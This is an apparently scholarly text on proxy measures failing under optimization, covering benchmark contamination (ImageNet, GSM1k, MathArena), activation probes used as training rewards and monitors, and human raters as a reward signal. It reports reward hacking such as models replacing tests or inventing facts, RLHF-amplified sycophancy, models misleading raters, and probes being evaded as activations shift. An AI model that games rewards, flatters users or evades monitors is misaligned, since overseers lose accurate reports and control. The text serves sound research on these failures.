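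The gap between state test scores and NAEP scores has kept growing, but more slowly. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compares the two between 2009 and 2024, using only periods in which a state kept its scoring comparable. On average, state scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. Earlier, the gap for white fourth graders' reading in Texas had grown by about 0.09 standard deviations every two years.

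The same study shows that an audit of a single state can be weak. NAEP typically tests only about 1,750 students per state, grade and subject, and about half of the variation between states in its two-year trends is noise. Even after correction for such errors, the estimated correlation between the true state and NAEP trends is between 0.5 and 0.9, depending on the period and on how much error the state tests contain. The tests therefore seem to measure partly different skills, and some of the gap may be real learning that NAEP doesn't cover.

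Audit questions can also be put inside the exam. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports three pilot studies on mathematics tests with known inflation, in which the added questions often worked as expected. The same students answer both kinds of question in one sitting, so differences in effort or in who takes the test can't explain a gap between the two scores.

### ImageNet, rebuilt from its instructions

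In the 2010s, researchers had a similar worry about ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They had tested and adjusted image-recognition models on the same photographs for almost ten years, so scores might have risen because the models were tuned to those particular pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by repeating the original procedure to make a new test set.

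Recht and colleagues collected candidate photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet had used, choosing ones uploaded during a similar period. Paid workers then saw grids of 48 images and marked every image that belonged to a given category. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who marked it is its *selection frequency*. The grids also contained original ImageNet pictures, so the researchers could choose new images with a similar mix of selection frequencies to the originals. The finished set had 10,000 images. They also rebuilt CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, with 2,000 new images.

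Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. Random sampling could explain only about one point of the drop. The remaining explanations were that the models had been tuned to the old images and that a distribution shift had made the new images harder.

A single model's drop can't show which explanation is right, so Recht and colleagues compared models from different years. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the same test set. If tuning had caused the drop, the later models should have lost more accuracy and some should have fallen in the ranking. But the ranking hardly changed, and the best models lost slightly less. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images.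 Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder.

The smaller drops for later models are less impressive than they look, because the same increase in difficulty takes fewer points off a model that makes few errors. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which a classifier with skill s correctly labels an image of difficulty t with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every image gets harder by the same amount, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls equally for every classifier, but accuracy itself does not. The published CIFAR-10 scores fit this closely. The best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5% and a much weaker one from 85.6% to 73.1%, and both are drops of about 0.45 in Φ⁻¹(accuracy).

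On ImageNet, the shift that took AlexNet, an influential early model, from 56.5% to 44.0% would have taken the best model from 82.9% to 73.7%. The best model actually scored 72.2%, so after adjusting for the scale, it lost about as much as AlexNet or very slightly more. The extra 1.5 points are close to the sampling error, so the result still counts against the idea that years of tuning had produced most of the progress. However, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't rule out tuning that inflated every model's score by a similar amount, as in the case where both X and Y had prepared.

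The scores were also sensitive to the choice of images. Average accuracy on the images with the highest selection frequencies from the same Flickr pool was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set, instead of 11.8 points lower. The labels were correct in both sets.

A year later, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a fault in the matching, which is a case of regressional Goodhart in the construction of the audit test itself. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency. Suppose eight out of ten mark a new Flickr image and eight out of ten mark an original ImageNet image. The Flickr image is more likely to be an unclear picture that scored high by chance, because it comes from an unfiltered pool with many unclear pictures, while ImageNet's creators had already removed most such pictures.

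Engstrom and colleagues work out the size of the effect in a simplified model. If true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution in the Flickr pool and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet, matching with n workers gives a mixture in which only a share

n / (n + α + β)

follows the ImageNet distribution, while the rest looks like the unfiltered pool. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, that share is about 71%. More workers would improve the match, but no finite number would make it exact.

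They then measured each image again with 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were less clear. After they corrected for this bias, 3.6 points of the 11.7-point average drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. The copying error therefore accounted for more than two-thirds of the apparent loss, and any tuning effect common to all the models can be no larger than the remainder.

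### GSM1k and the models that dropped

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. It became a standard test of mathematical reasoning for language models, and its questions spread across the internet. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style that people wrote without help from language models.

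The GSM1k team put unusual effort into making its copy equivalent to GSM8K. Writers saw three GSM8K examples and wrote a problem with the same number of steps, and the team then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched too. People asked to pick the one new problem out of a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the copy was if anything slightly easier. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K's publication also did about equally well on both sets. These models are the closest match to Model X, but both are weak at arithmetic, so their scores had little room to differ.

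In the final version of the paper, the largest drops were about 8 points. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower on the new problems in almost every version and size, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop, and people found the new problems no harder, so extra difficulty can't easily explain the other models' losses.

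Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model 25 times its size. A drop therefore did not mean that a model had only memorized answers.

To look for memorization, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test problems, which is usually higher for text the model was trained on. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the size of the drop, so memorization seems to explain only part of it. Math-Shepherd, which had one of the largest drops, assigned the test problems a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a reward model that scored steps of reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this passed on information about GSM8K solutions without the problems themselves. The Llemma models were trained on a few GSM8K problems, but their scores hardly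 dropped. Developers can also inflate a score without leaked test problems, by training on similar problems or by keeping whichever version of a model does best on the benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues give two possible reasons why the strongest models did about as well on the new problems as on the old ones. The models' developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones. The researchers lean toward the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and it would be odd for Mistral to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

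A short calculation supports this. Suppose a model can solve a share p of new problems and has memorized the answers to a share m of the old ones, regardless of their difficulty. It scores p + m(1 − p) on the old test and p on the new one, a drop of m(1 − p). With 30% of the answers memorized, a model that can solve half of the new problems drops by 15 points, but one that can solve 95% drops by only 1.5. A small drop therefore means that a strong model's old score is about right, but not that its training data was clean.

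### Tests that renew themselves

A copy stops being fresh once it is public, so newer projects use sources that keep producing questions. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on annual mathematics competitions shortly after they take place. To look for inflation on older exams, it compares scores on the 2024 and 2025 versions of AIME, an American competition, and uses human results to correct for difficulty. If the top 10% of contestants score lower one year, for example, a model of similar ability should too.

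Many models did better on the 2024 exam than this comparison predicted, often by 10 to 20 points and in one case by about 40. The discrepancy was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition that developers are less likely to have included in training data. This contrast is useful because the human comparison assumes that whatever makes an exam harder for people makes it equally hard for models, and if that were generally false, it should affect both competitions. But each exam has only 30 problems, so one unusual problem changes a score by more than 3 points.

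Even a new exam may contain problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues found this for eight AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT 2025 problem, though these were mostly easy and made little difference to the results. By May 2026 MathArena had gone beyond annual exams. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes weekly and monthly updates, and the project retires tests that no longer distinguish between models.

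Comparing a model's scores on puzzles posted before and after its training cutoff doesn't control for difficulty. Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 23,777 puzzles from an online forum for *Puzzling-Bench*, including 254 posted after the stated training cutoffs of six of the nine models they tested. A lower score on the newest puzzles could mean either that a model had remembered older answers or that the newer puzzles are harder. The training periods of the other three models overlap with the newest puzzles, so a similar drop for all nine would point toward harder puzzles. But only 56 of the newest puzzles were in the main evaluation, and the overlap doesn't prove that the three models saw them in training. Sharma and colleagues conclude that their comparison can't separate the effect of having seen a puzzle from the effect of its difficulty.

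A modified copy of a test can also be harder than the original. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that when researchers changed the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and treats these drops as a sign of overfitting to the original tasks. Without a comparison model that could not have prepared for those tasks, though, the scores may have fallen because the changes made the tasks harder.

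The same paper has far stronger evidence about GSM8K, based on copied test questions rather than a gap in scores. The researchers gave base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing past the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write other test questions that were not in its input. It reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K test set, counting only exact matches that included the reference answer, compared with 0.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

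Marking every reproduced problem as wrong lowers ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91.2% to 17.2%. The lower figure almost certainly understates ERNIE's ability, because a model can memorize a problem it could also have solved. A fresh copy of the test would give a much better estimate, but GSM1k may no longer be fresh enough, since Zhang and colleagues had promised to publish it by June 2025.

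## Probes of a model's internal activity used as a training signal

A probe reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, whereas a test such as GSM8K scores only what the model writes. Developers mostly use probes to monitor finished models, but some have begun to use them as a reward or penalty during training, which puts the probe under optimization pressure.

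### From activations to a score

To build a probe, developers need labeled texts, such as requests that experts have marked as harmful or harmless. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the steps for a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. The developers run each text through the model and record the activations at one layer near the middle, which are a long list of numbers, x, for every token (a word or part of a word). The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results to get a score w·x for the token, and averages these scores over the text. Training adjusts the weights w until the averages match the labels as well as possible, and leaves the model unchanged. A text counts as harmful if its average is above a chosen threshold.

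A probe adds very little to the cost of running the model, because the model computes its activations anyway. The probe that Kramár and colleagues preferred was more than 10,000 times cheaper than having a language model read the same requests.

Researchers often measure a probe's accuracy by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. A high AUROC on ordinary text is evidence that the probe is a valid proxy before optimization begins, but it can be misleading.

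### Learning the task from the labels

A probe may score well because it learned the task from its labels, not because the model's activations represent the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with ELMo, an early language model. Their probes read ELMo's activations for each word and predicted its part of speech from 45 possible tags. For comparison, they created a control task that assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag.

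A probe built as a small neural network got 97.3% of the real tags right, but also 92.8% of the random ones. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right but only 71.2% of the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores *selectivity*. It was 4.5 points for the neural network and 26.0 for the linear probe, so the neural network's high score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. An ordinary held-out test would not have revealed this, because new sentences mostly reuse the same words. Shrinking the network's middle layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

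Control tasks have their own weaknesses. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe got 74.48% of the random tags right. By that measure it was the least selective probe tested, but the study's other evidence suggested the opposite. The researchers questioned the assumption that activations can't contain anything useful for a random task. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show whether a probe relied on the intended property, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains.

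A control works best when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examined internal states from different points in a model's reasoning. States from early points led to success more often, so a probe could have predicted success from position alone. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, with AUROC higher by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. The original worry still applies because most probes of language models learn from task labels, as Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probe with Participation Trophies*.

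### Properties that occur together

A probe can also detect something real in the activations that only accompanies the target, such as answer length. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, dropped simpler probes after early experiments because those probes' scores depended heavily on answer length.

A probe meant to detect lies may instead detect the prompt that produced them. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had language models answer factual questions either as a helpful assistant or in a role such as a flat-earther. The system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, set the role. Most earlier probes separated true answers from false ones well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every false answer followed a role-playing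 prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could have scored perfectly by detecting the prompt.

The researchers then placed both kinds of answer after the same role-playing prompt. One probe reads the activations after the model is asked "Did you lie?" Its score fell from 0.901 to 0.328. A score below 0.5 means the probe usually ranks the false answer as more truthful, much like the reversed reward −R.

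The score of another probe, trained on a large collection of honest and dishonest chat answers, barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901. But the probe failed a different test, in which the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one followed it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, the model might give "(13)" or "[11]". The probe scored 0.032, so it was detecting obedience to the instruction almost perfectly.

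To tell whether a probe detects the true answer or the answer the model is supposed to give, researchers need examples where the two differ. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains that if the two always match, testing on more examples of the same kind cannot show which one the probe detects.

Von Klinski and colleagues added such examples to a probe's training data by including questions that the model was told to answer wrongly. Their probe scored 0.976 with the shared role-playing prompt and 1.000 on the formatting test. The improvement on role-playing is better evidence than the perfect formatting score, which is unsurprising because they designed the training data to remove that confusion. The improvement also shows that the earlier probes had missed information that the activations contained. Other confusions probably remain. On a different model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored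 almost perfectly on all three of the researchers' tests for specific confusions but only 0.171 with the shared prompt.

One objection is that a model playing a flat-earther isn't clearly lying. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie by what the model says in its default role, so a probe built to track the current role's beliefs would fail their test even if it worked as intended. Whether such role-play should count as lying is a question of construct validity, which AUROC can't answer.

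### New kinds of text

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short requests and tested them on prompts that could approach a million tokens. To make the long attacks, they inserted harmful requests before, after or among large amounts of code. The table shows how often each of five kinds of probe missed an attack and how often it flagged a harmless long prompt.

| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
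|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest-scoring ten-token stretch | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

A made-up example shows why averaging fails. Suppose harmful tokens score +5, harmless ones score −1, and the threshold is zero. A prompt with 1,000 harmful tokens and 200 harmless ones averages +4. If the same 1,000 harmful tokens appear in a 900,000-token prompt, the average is about −0.99, which is below the threshold even though the probe scores each token as before.

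Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution but creates a problem like that of best-of-n sampling, because a harmless prompt with 900,000 tokens has 900,000 chances to produce a mistakenly high score. Averaging scores over stretches of ten tokens removes much of that noise. This averaging worked nearly as well as training on long prompts, which took 22 times as much compute.

Nobody had trained anything to evade these probes, so the misses came from distribution shift. The plain average was a reasonable proxy for short requests but nearly useless for long ones. A claim about a probe's initial validity therefore has to specify the kind of text it applies to.

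### Probes as a reward for fewer false statements

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to make fewer false statements. Checking facts is expensive, so they did it once and then trained probes to predict the results.

The expensive grader was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model. Gemma wrote several long answers to each of about 21,000 questions, and Gemini picked out every checkable claim, about 65 per answer. Gemini then checked each claim twice with a web search. If the two checks disagreed, the researchers treated the claim as undecided. Of nearly 5 million claims, 65.5% were supported, 22.9% were unsupported, and the rest were undecided.

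Two probes were trained on these labels to locate claims in an answer and flag the likely false ones. Gemma then had to keep, correct or retract each flagged claim. Gemini graded about 660,000 of the untrained model's attempts to fix unsupported claims, and judged that 14.7% of the corrections and 69.4% of the retractions had succeeded. Two more probes were trained to predict these grades, and their predictions became the main part of the reward. Gemma also checked that each attempt was readable and specific. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini directly.

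During training, the policy writes a correction, a frozen copy of the starting model processes it, and the reward probes score the copy's activations. This is possible because a model can process text it didn't write. The same text in the same context always gets the same score, however much training has changed the policy. The policy can therefore raise its score only by writing something different, although it may still produce texts that the probes misjudge.

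The headline result was a 58% reduction in false claims, but only 10 percentage points came from the policy making fewer of them on its own. Another 35 points came from the rest of each answer becoming more accurate after corrections and retractions were inserted as the policy wrote it. The last 13 points came from the false claims that these insertions fixed. The full result also used best-of-32 sampling, in which the reward probes chose among 32 attempts at each fix. The published figures imply that the untrained model, with the same monitoring and a single attempt at each fix, already achieved a reduction of about 31%, so training and the extra attempts together added about 27 points.

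### Whether the reward probes stayed accurate

The best evidence is that the expensive grader rated the policy's answers better as training went on. Gemini found an average of 15.8 false claims in the trained policy's answers before any corrections, down from 17.5. The total number of claims stayed at about 63, so the policy had not just learned to say less. With one attempt per claim, it successfully corrected or retracted about 52% of the false claims that the probes flagged, up from 17%. The share of successful corrections was still rising when training stopped at step 360, so there was no sign of overoptimization by then.

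Prasad and colleagues also applied the reward probes to the trained policy's own activations to pick the best of 32 attempts. The success rate was almost the same as with the frozen copy's activations, so training had not noticeably disrupted the information the probes rely on.

The probes could still find better corrections among the trained policy's attempts. Using them to choose from 32 attempts raised the share of flagged false claims that the policy successfully corrected from 16.5% to 22.9%. But retractions became less common, so the overall success rate rose by only 3 points, compared with about 14 points for the untrained model. Either the trained policy's attempts had become more alike or the probes had become worse at ranking them. Comparing the probes' predictions with Gemini's grades at several stages of training would show which.

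The two monitoring probes detected about 62% of false claims before training and 61% after. This is weaker evidence about robustness, because training did not reward the policy for changing their scores.

The detailed results also show that the reward didn't measure whether the model should have left a claim alone. Standing by a claim earned no reward, and the reward probes had learned only from attempts to fix false claims. The monitoring probes wrongly flagged about one true claim per answer. The untrained model stood by such claims 37% of the time, but the trained model almost never did. The fault in the reward existed before training, and optimization made it visible. Unlike the reward, the 58% figure counts these abandoned true claims as errors.

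All of this evidence depends on Gemini, which labeled the training data and evaluated the results using the same instructions. The evaluation would therefore not reveal errors that the probes learned from Gemini, just as a gold model does not reveal errors it shares with its proxy. Prasad and colleagues audited many of the labels by hand, but a different grader would have been a more independent check. They also acknowledge that more optimization might eventually break the probes.

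### Three environments with known loopholes

Wong and colleagues deliberately built three environments in which Qwen3-4B, a small open model, tends to learn to exploit a flaw in the reward. They ran each setting ten times, with the training data in a different order each time.

In the coding environment, the model earns 3 points for passing a problem's tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, but it can exploit this by replacing the tests with its own. In the medical environment, the model answers patients who suggest a diagnosis, and the patient's suggested diagnosis is wrong half the time. Agreeing with a physician's reference answer earns 1 point, but agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion earns half a point. In the biography environment, the reward combines the number of facts, the share that are true and the quality of the writing. Doubling the weight on the number of facts leads the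 model to invent them.

The researchers know about each flaw, so they can label every answer. They then add a grader, either a probe or a language model acting as a judge, and penalize the answers it flags. The grader is a proxy for whether the model exploited the flaw.

### Graders that make random errors

To learn which errors matter, Wong and colleagues compared real graders in the coding environment with artificial ones. They made the artificial graders by randomly flipping some of the correct labels, producing accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50%. The artificial graders with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or beat real graders of equal or higher accuracy, both at preventing exploitation and improving the model's programming.

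Accuracy is a crude basis for this comparison, because it combines missed exploits with false alarms. Suppose a grader flags a share r of exploits and a share f of honest answers, and each flag costs 3 points. A successful exploit earns 3.5 points before the penalty. Wong and colleagues put the model's honest success rate at about 35% when exploitation takes off, so an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 points. The advantage of exploiting the flaw is then

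(3.5 − 3r) − (1.55 − 3f) = 1.95 − 3(r − f).

Only the difference r − f matters, and exploitation stops paying once it exceeds 0.65. The table uses the real graders' accuracy before training.

| Grader | Accuracy | Exploits flagged (r) | Other answers flagged (f) | r − f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Random errors | 70% | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 10% | 0.41 |
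| Language-model judge | 86% | 67% | 4% | 0.64 |

By this calculation, the probe should have discouraged exploitation about as well as the 70% random grader, and the judge should have done considerably better. But the judge did no better than the random grader. The balance of misses and false alarms is therefore unlikely to explain the judge's poor result, although the calculation doesn't account for how the training method rescales rewards.

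The pattern of errors is a better explanation. If errors are random, every kind of exploit is equally likely to be penalized, so the model gains nothing by changing the style or wording of its answer. Consistent errors are more like Grader B's, and training can make them more common.

A comparison of two judges supports this reading. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 had almost the same accuracy before training (85.7% and 85.2%), but policies trained with them solved 12.7% and 19.4% of the test problems, respectively. The random graders are only a research tool, since making one requires the correct labels. The comparison also covers only one small model and one environment.

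### One answer, two sets of activations

In some of the runs, the model ended up passing the probe while still misbehaving. The probe may always have misjudged answers of that kind, or training may have changed the activations it reads, since the penalty used activations from the model being trained.

Wong and colleagues separate these two cases by scoring the same answers twice, once with the starting model's activations and once with the trained model's. If the probe misses a bad answer even with the starting model's activations, the error existed before training. Any difference between the two scores comes from changes to the model, since the text is identical. With the original coding probe, scores from the trained model averaged 0.24 lower on a 0-to-1 scale (95% interval 0.12 to 0.37).

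The probe's existing errors appeared first, and the activations changed later. Running this probe on a frozen copy, as Prasad and colleagues did, would therefore not have prevented the early failures. It could have prevented the later ones, but a frozen copy's activations show how the starting model processes a text, so they may not reveal knowledge or aims that the policy acquired in training.

Adding an ordinary validity check gives a fuller diagnosis. The percentages here are invented.

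| Who wrote the answers | Whose activations the probe reads | Bad answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Starting model | 85% |
| Trained model | Starting model | 60% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 40% |

The 15% missed in the top row is a failure of initial validity. The next 25 points come from new kinds of answer, and the last 20 come from changed activations. "Errors the probe always had" can therefore include some that no check on the starting model's own answers would have found, because that model rarely wrote the kinds of answer that expose them.

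In the biography environment, the probe caught 68% of bad answers in a check before training, but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. This single before-and-after comparison isn't enough to determine how much of the drop came from new kinds of answer and how much from changed activations.

### What the comparison requires

The method needs a saved copy of the starting model and access to its activations. An outside researcher who can only send questions to a finished product has neither.

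It also needs reliable labels for the trained model's answers, because a lower score isn't always a bad sign. In one of Wong and colleagues' runs, an overly sensitive probe initially flagged about 60% of answers, all of them wrongly. Its scores fell during training as the activations changed, but the model never exploited the flaw, so the change made the probe more accurate, though without labels the run would have looked like a failure.

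Labels are easy to get in the coding environment, where the researchers can run the real tests, but they are less certain elsewhere. Human reviewers agreed with 88.5% of the automatic fact-checker's verdicts on biographies. For a property such as honesty, labels for a trained model's answers may be no more reliable than the probe.

Results also vary between training runs. The researchers built another probe from the outputs of three unpenalized runs, then used it as a penalty. When they repeated training with the data in the same orders as in those three runs, the activations behind the probe's scores showed no measurable change. With seven new orders, the scores fell by an average of 0.32, a drop that a developer who tried only the original three would have missed.

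Even if none of ten runs goes wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Each of these runs took 8 to 12 hours on a high-end processor, so repeating them was practical. Few developers could afford to train a leading model ten times just to check a probe.

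## Human approval as a training signal

Researchers usually settle doubts about a probe, a benchmark or a reward model by asking people, but human approval is also a proxy. Researchers can measure its initial validity by comparing raters' judgments with one another, with experts' judgments, and with answers known to be right or wrong.

### How often raters agree

In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI answers in pairs from HH-RLHF, a public collection of crowdworkers' preferences. Their choices matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The researchers who made the collection had agreed with their crowdworkers 63% of the time.

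Suppose that every pair has a better answer and that all raters are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. If each rater is right with probability q, two raters agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 63% then means each rater is right about 75% of the time, and 56.1% means about 67%. Such raters would resemble Grader A, the noisy grader, and averaging several raters' judgments would remove much of the noise.

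However, some of the disagreement is systematic. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that raters' inconsistency skewed in particular directions. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not correct this bias.

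Wu's study also swapped some answers after participants had chosen between them. The page where participants explained their decision showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had picked. They noticed the swap in only 9% of 200 trials. One participant had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the swapped answer, which described Lucifer as a planet. The choices may still have been sound, since people made them before the swap. But the result suggests that many preferences between unfamiliar texts are weak, and that a rater's stated reasons are poor evidence of why they chose an answer.

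Noisy labels are hard to spot afterward. Wu reversed a random share of the HH-RLHF labels and trained proxy reward models on the result. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. With half reversed, the labels contained no information, and picking the proxy's favorite of 64 answers did not raise the score from a gold model trained on the original labels. The proxy's own score still rose with every increase in the number of answers sampled, as one would expect from a proxy that was invalid from the start.

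### Long answers and agreeable answers

Raters slightly prefer answers with certain features, whether or not the answer is correct. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest preference for longer answers and a slight preference for a positive tone. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made users more confident in an answer even when the extra length didn't make it more accurate.

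Longer answers may contain more information, so a correlation between length and approval can't show whether people value the length itself. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this by rewriting answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, these features correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. People picked the flattering version about half the time.

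The reward models had apparently learned part of their preference for jargon from ordinary human choices. In a sample of their training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. Yet when the researchers added jargon themselves, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, which is another case of causal Goodhart.

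Agreement is harder to study, because agreeing with a user who is right is good behavior. The failure is sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with someone when the facts call for a correction. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI grader to judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer supported it. The grader matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test cases. The researchers applied it to HH-RLHF, to votes from Chatbot Arena (a website where users compare two models' answers), and to Community Alignment, a collection of judgments from people in five countries.

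The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

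The overall preference for agreement is weak, and some of it is justified because the user was right. But Chatbot Arena voters favored agreement most strongly in the last row, where it was least appropriate, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred a correction. The initial validity of human approval therefore depends on who is rating, what they are rating and what instructions they have, so a figure from one dataset is a poor guide to another.

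### A slight preference under pressure

A slight preference can have a large effect once a developer trains on it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a small skew toward length in preference data. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze the same effect mathematically for agreement with a user's false belief.

In an idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(kr), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and k is the amount of optimization pressure. Suppose raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief to one that corrects it 55% of the time, and the answers are otherwise equally good. A standard reward model would learn a reward gap of log(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by (0.55/0.45)^k.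 If the starting model agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time, the trained model does so 23% of the time at k = 1, 65% at k = 10 and 93% at k = 20.

For best-of-n sampling, the change in the rate of sycophancy is exactly

n Cov(g, uⁿ⁻¹),

where g is 1 for a sycophantic answer and 0 otherwise, and u is the answer's percentile by reward. With two draws this is the earlier formula for the first step of selection, with sycophancy in place of quality. Under stronger pressure, even a reward that prefers corrections on average can increase sycophancy, if a few agreeing answers have extremely high scores.

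Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. The average scores, measured before optimization, therefore predicted the direction of the change.

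### Raters before and after RLHF

These results concern reward models that imitate people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested human raters directly. The raters judged a model's answers from before and after RLHF, on tasks where the researchers knew the right answer.

One task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes with the passage, while the correct answers came from people with no time limit. The other task came from APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. Raters had ten minutes and could run the model's program on their own tests.

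The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python well, and paid them more for correct verdicts. The raters didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice. They stated how confident they were that each answer was correct, and confidence above 50% counted as approval.

For QuALITY, the team trained one policy with a reward model fitted to human ratings of similar arguments and another with a general reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. For APPS, a program earned the reward by passing the two easiest tests. This reward was meant to imitate raters, who wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average in a pilot study. It correlated with their verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as the raters correlated with one another (0.63) and better than actual correctness did (0.49).

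| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

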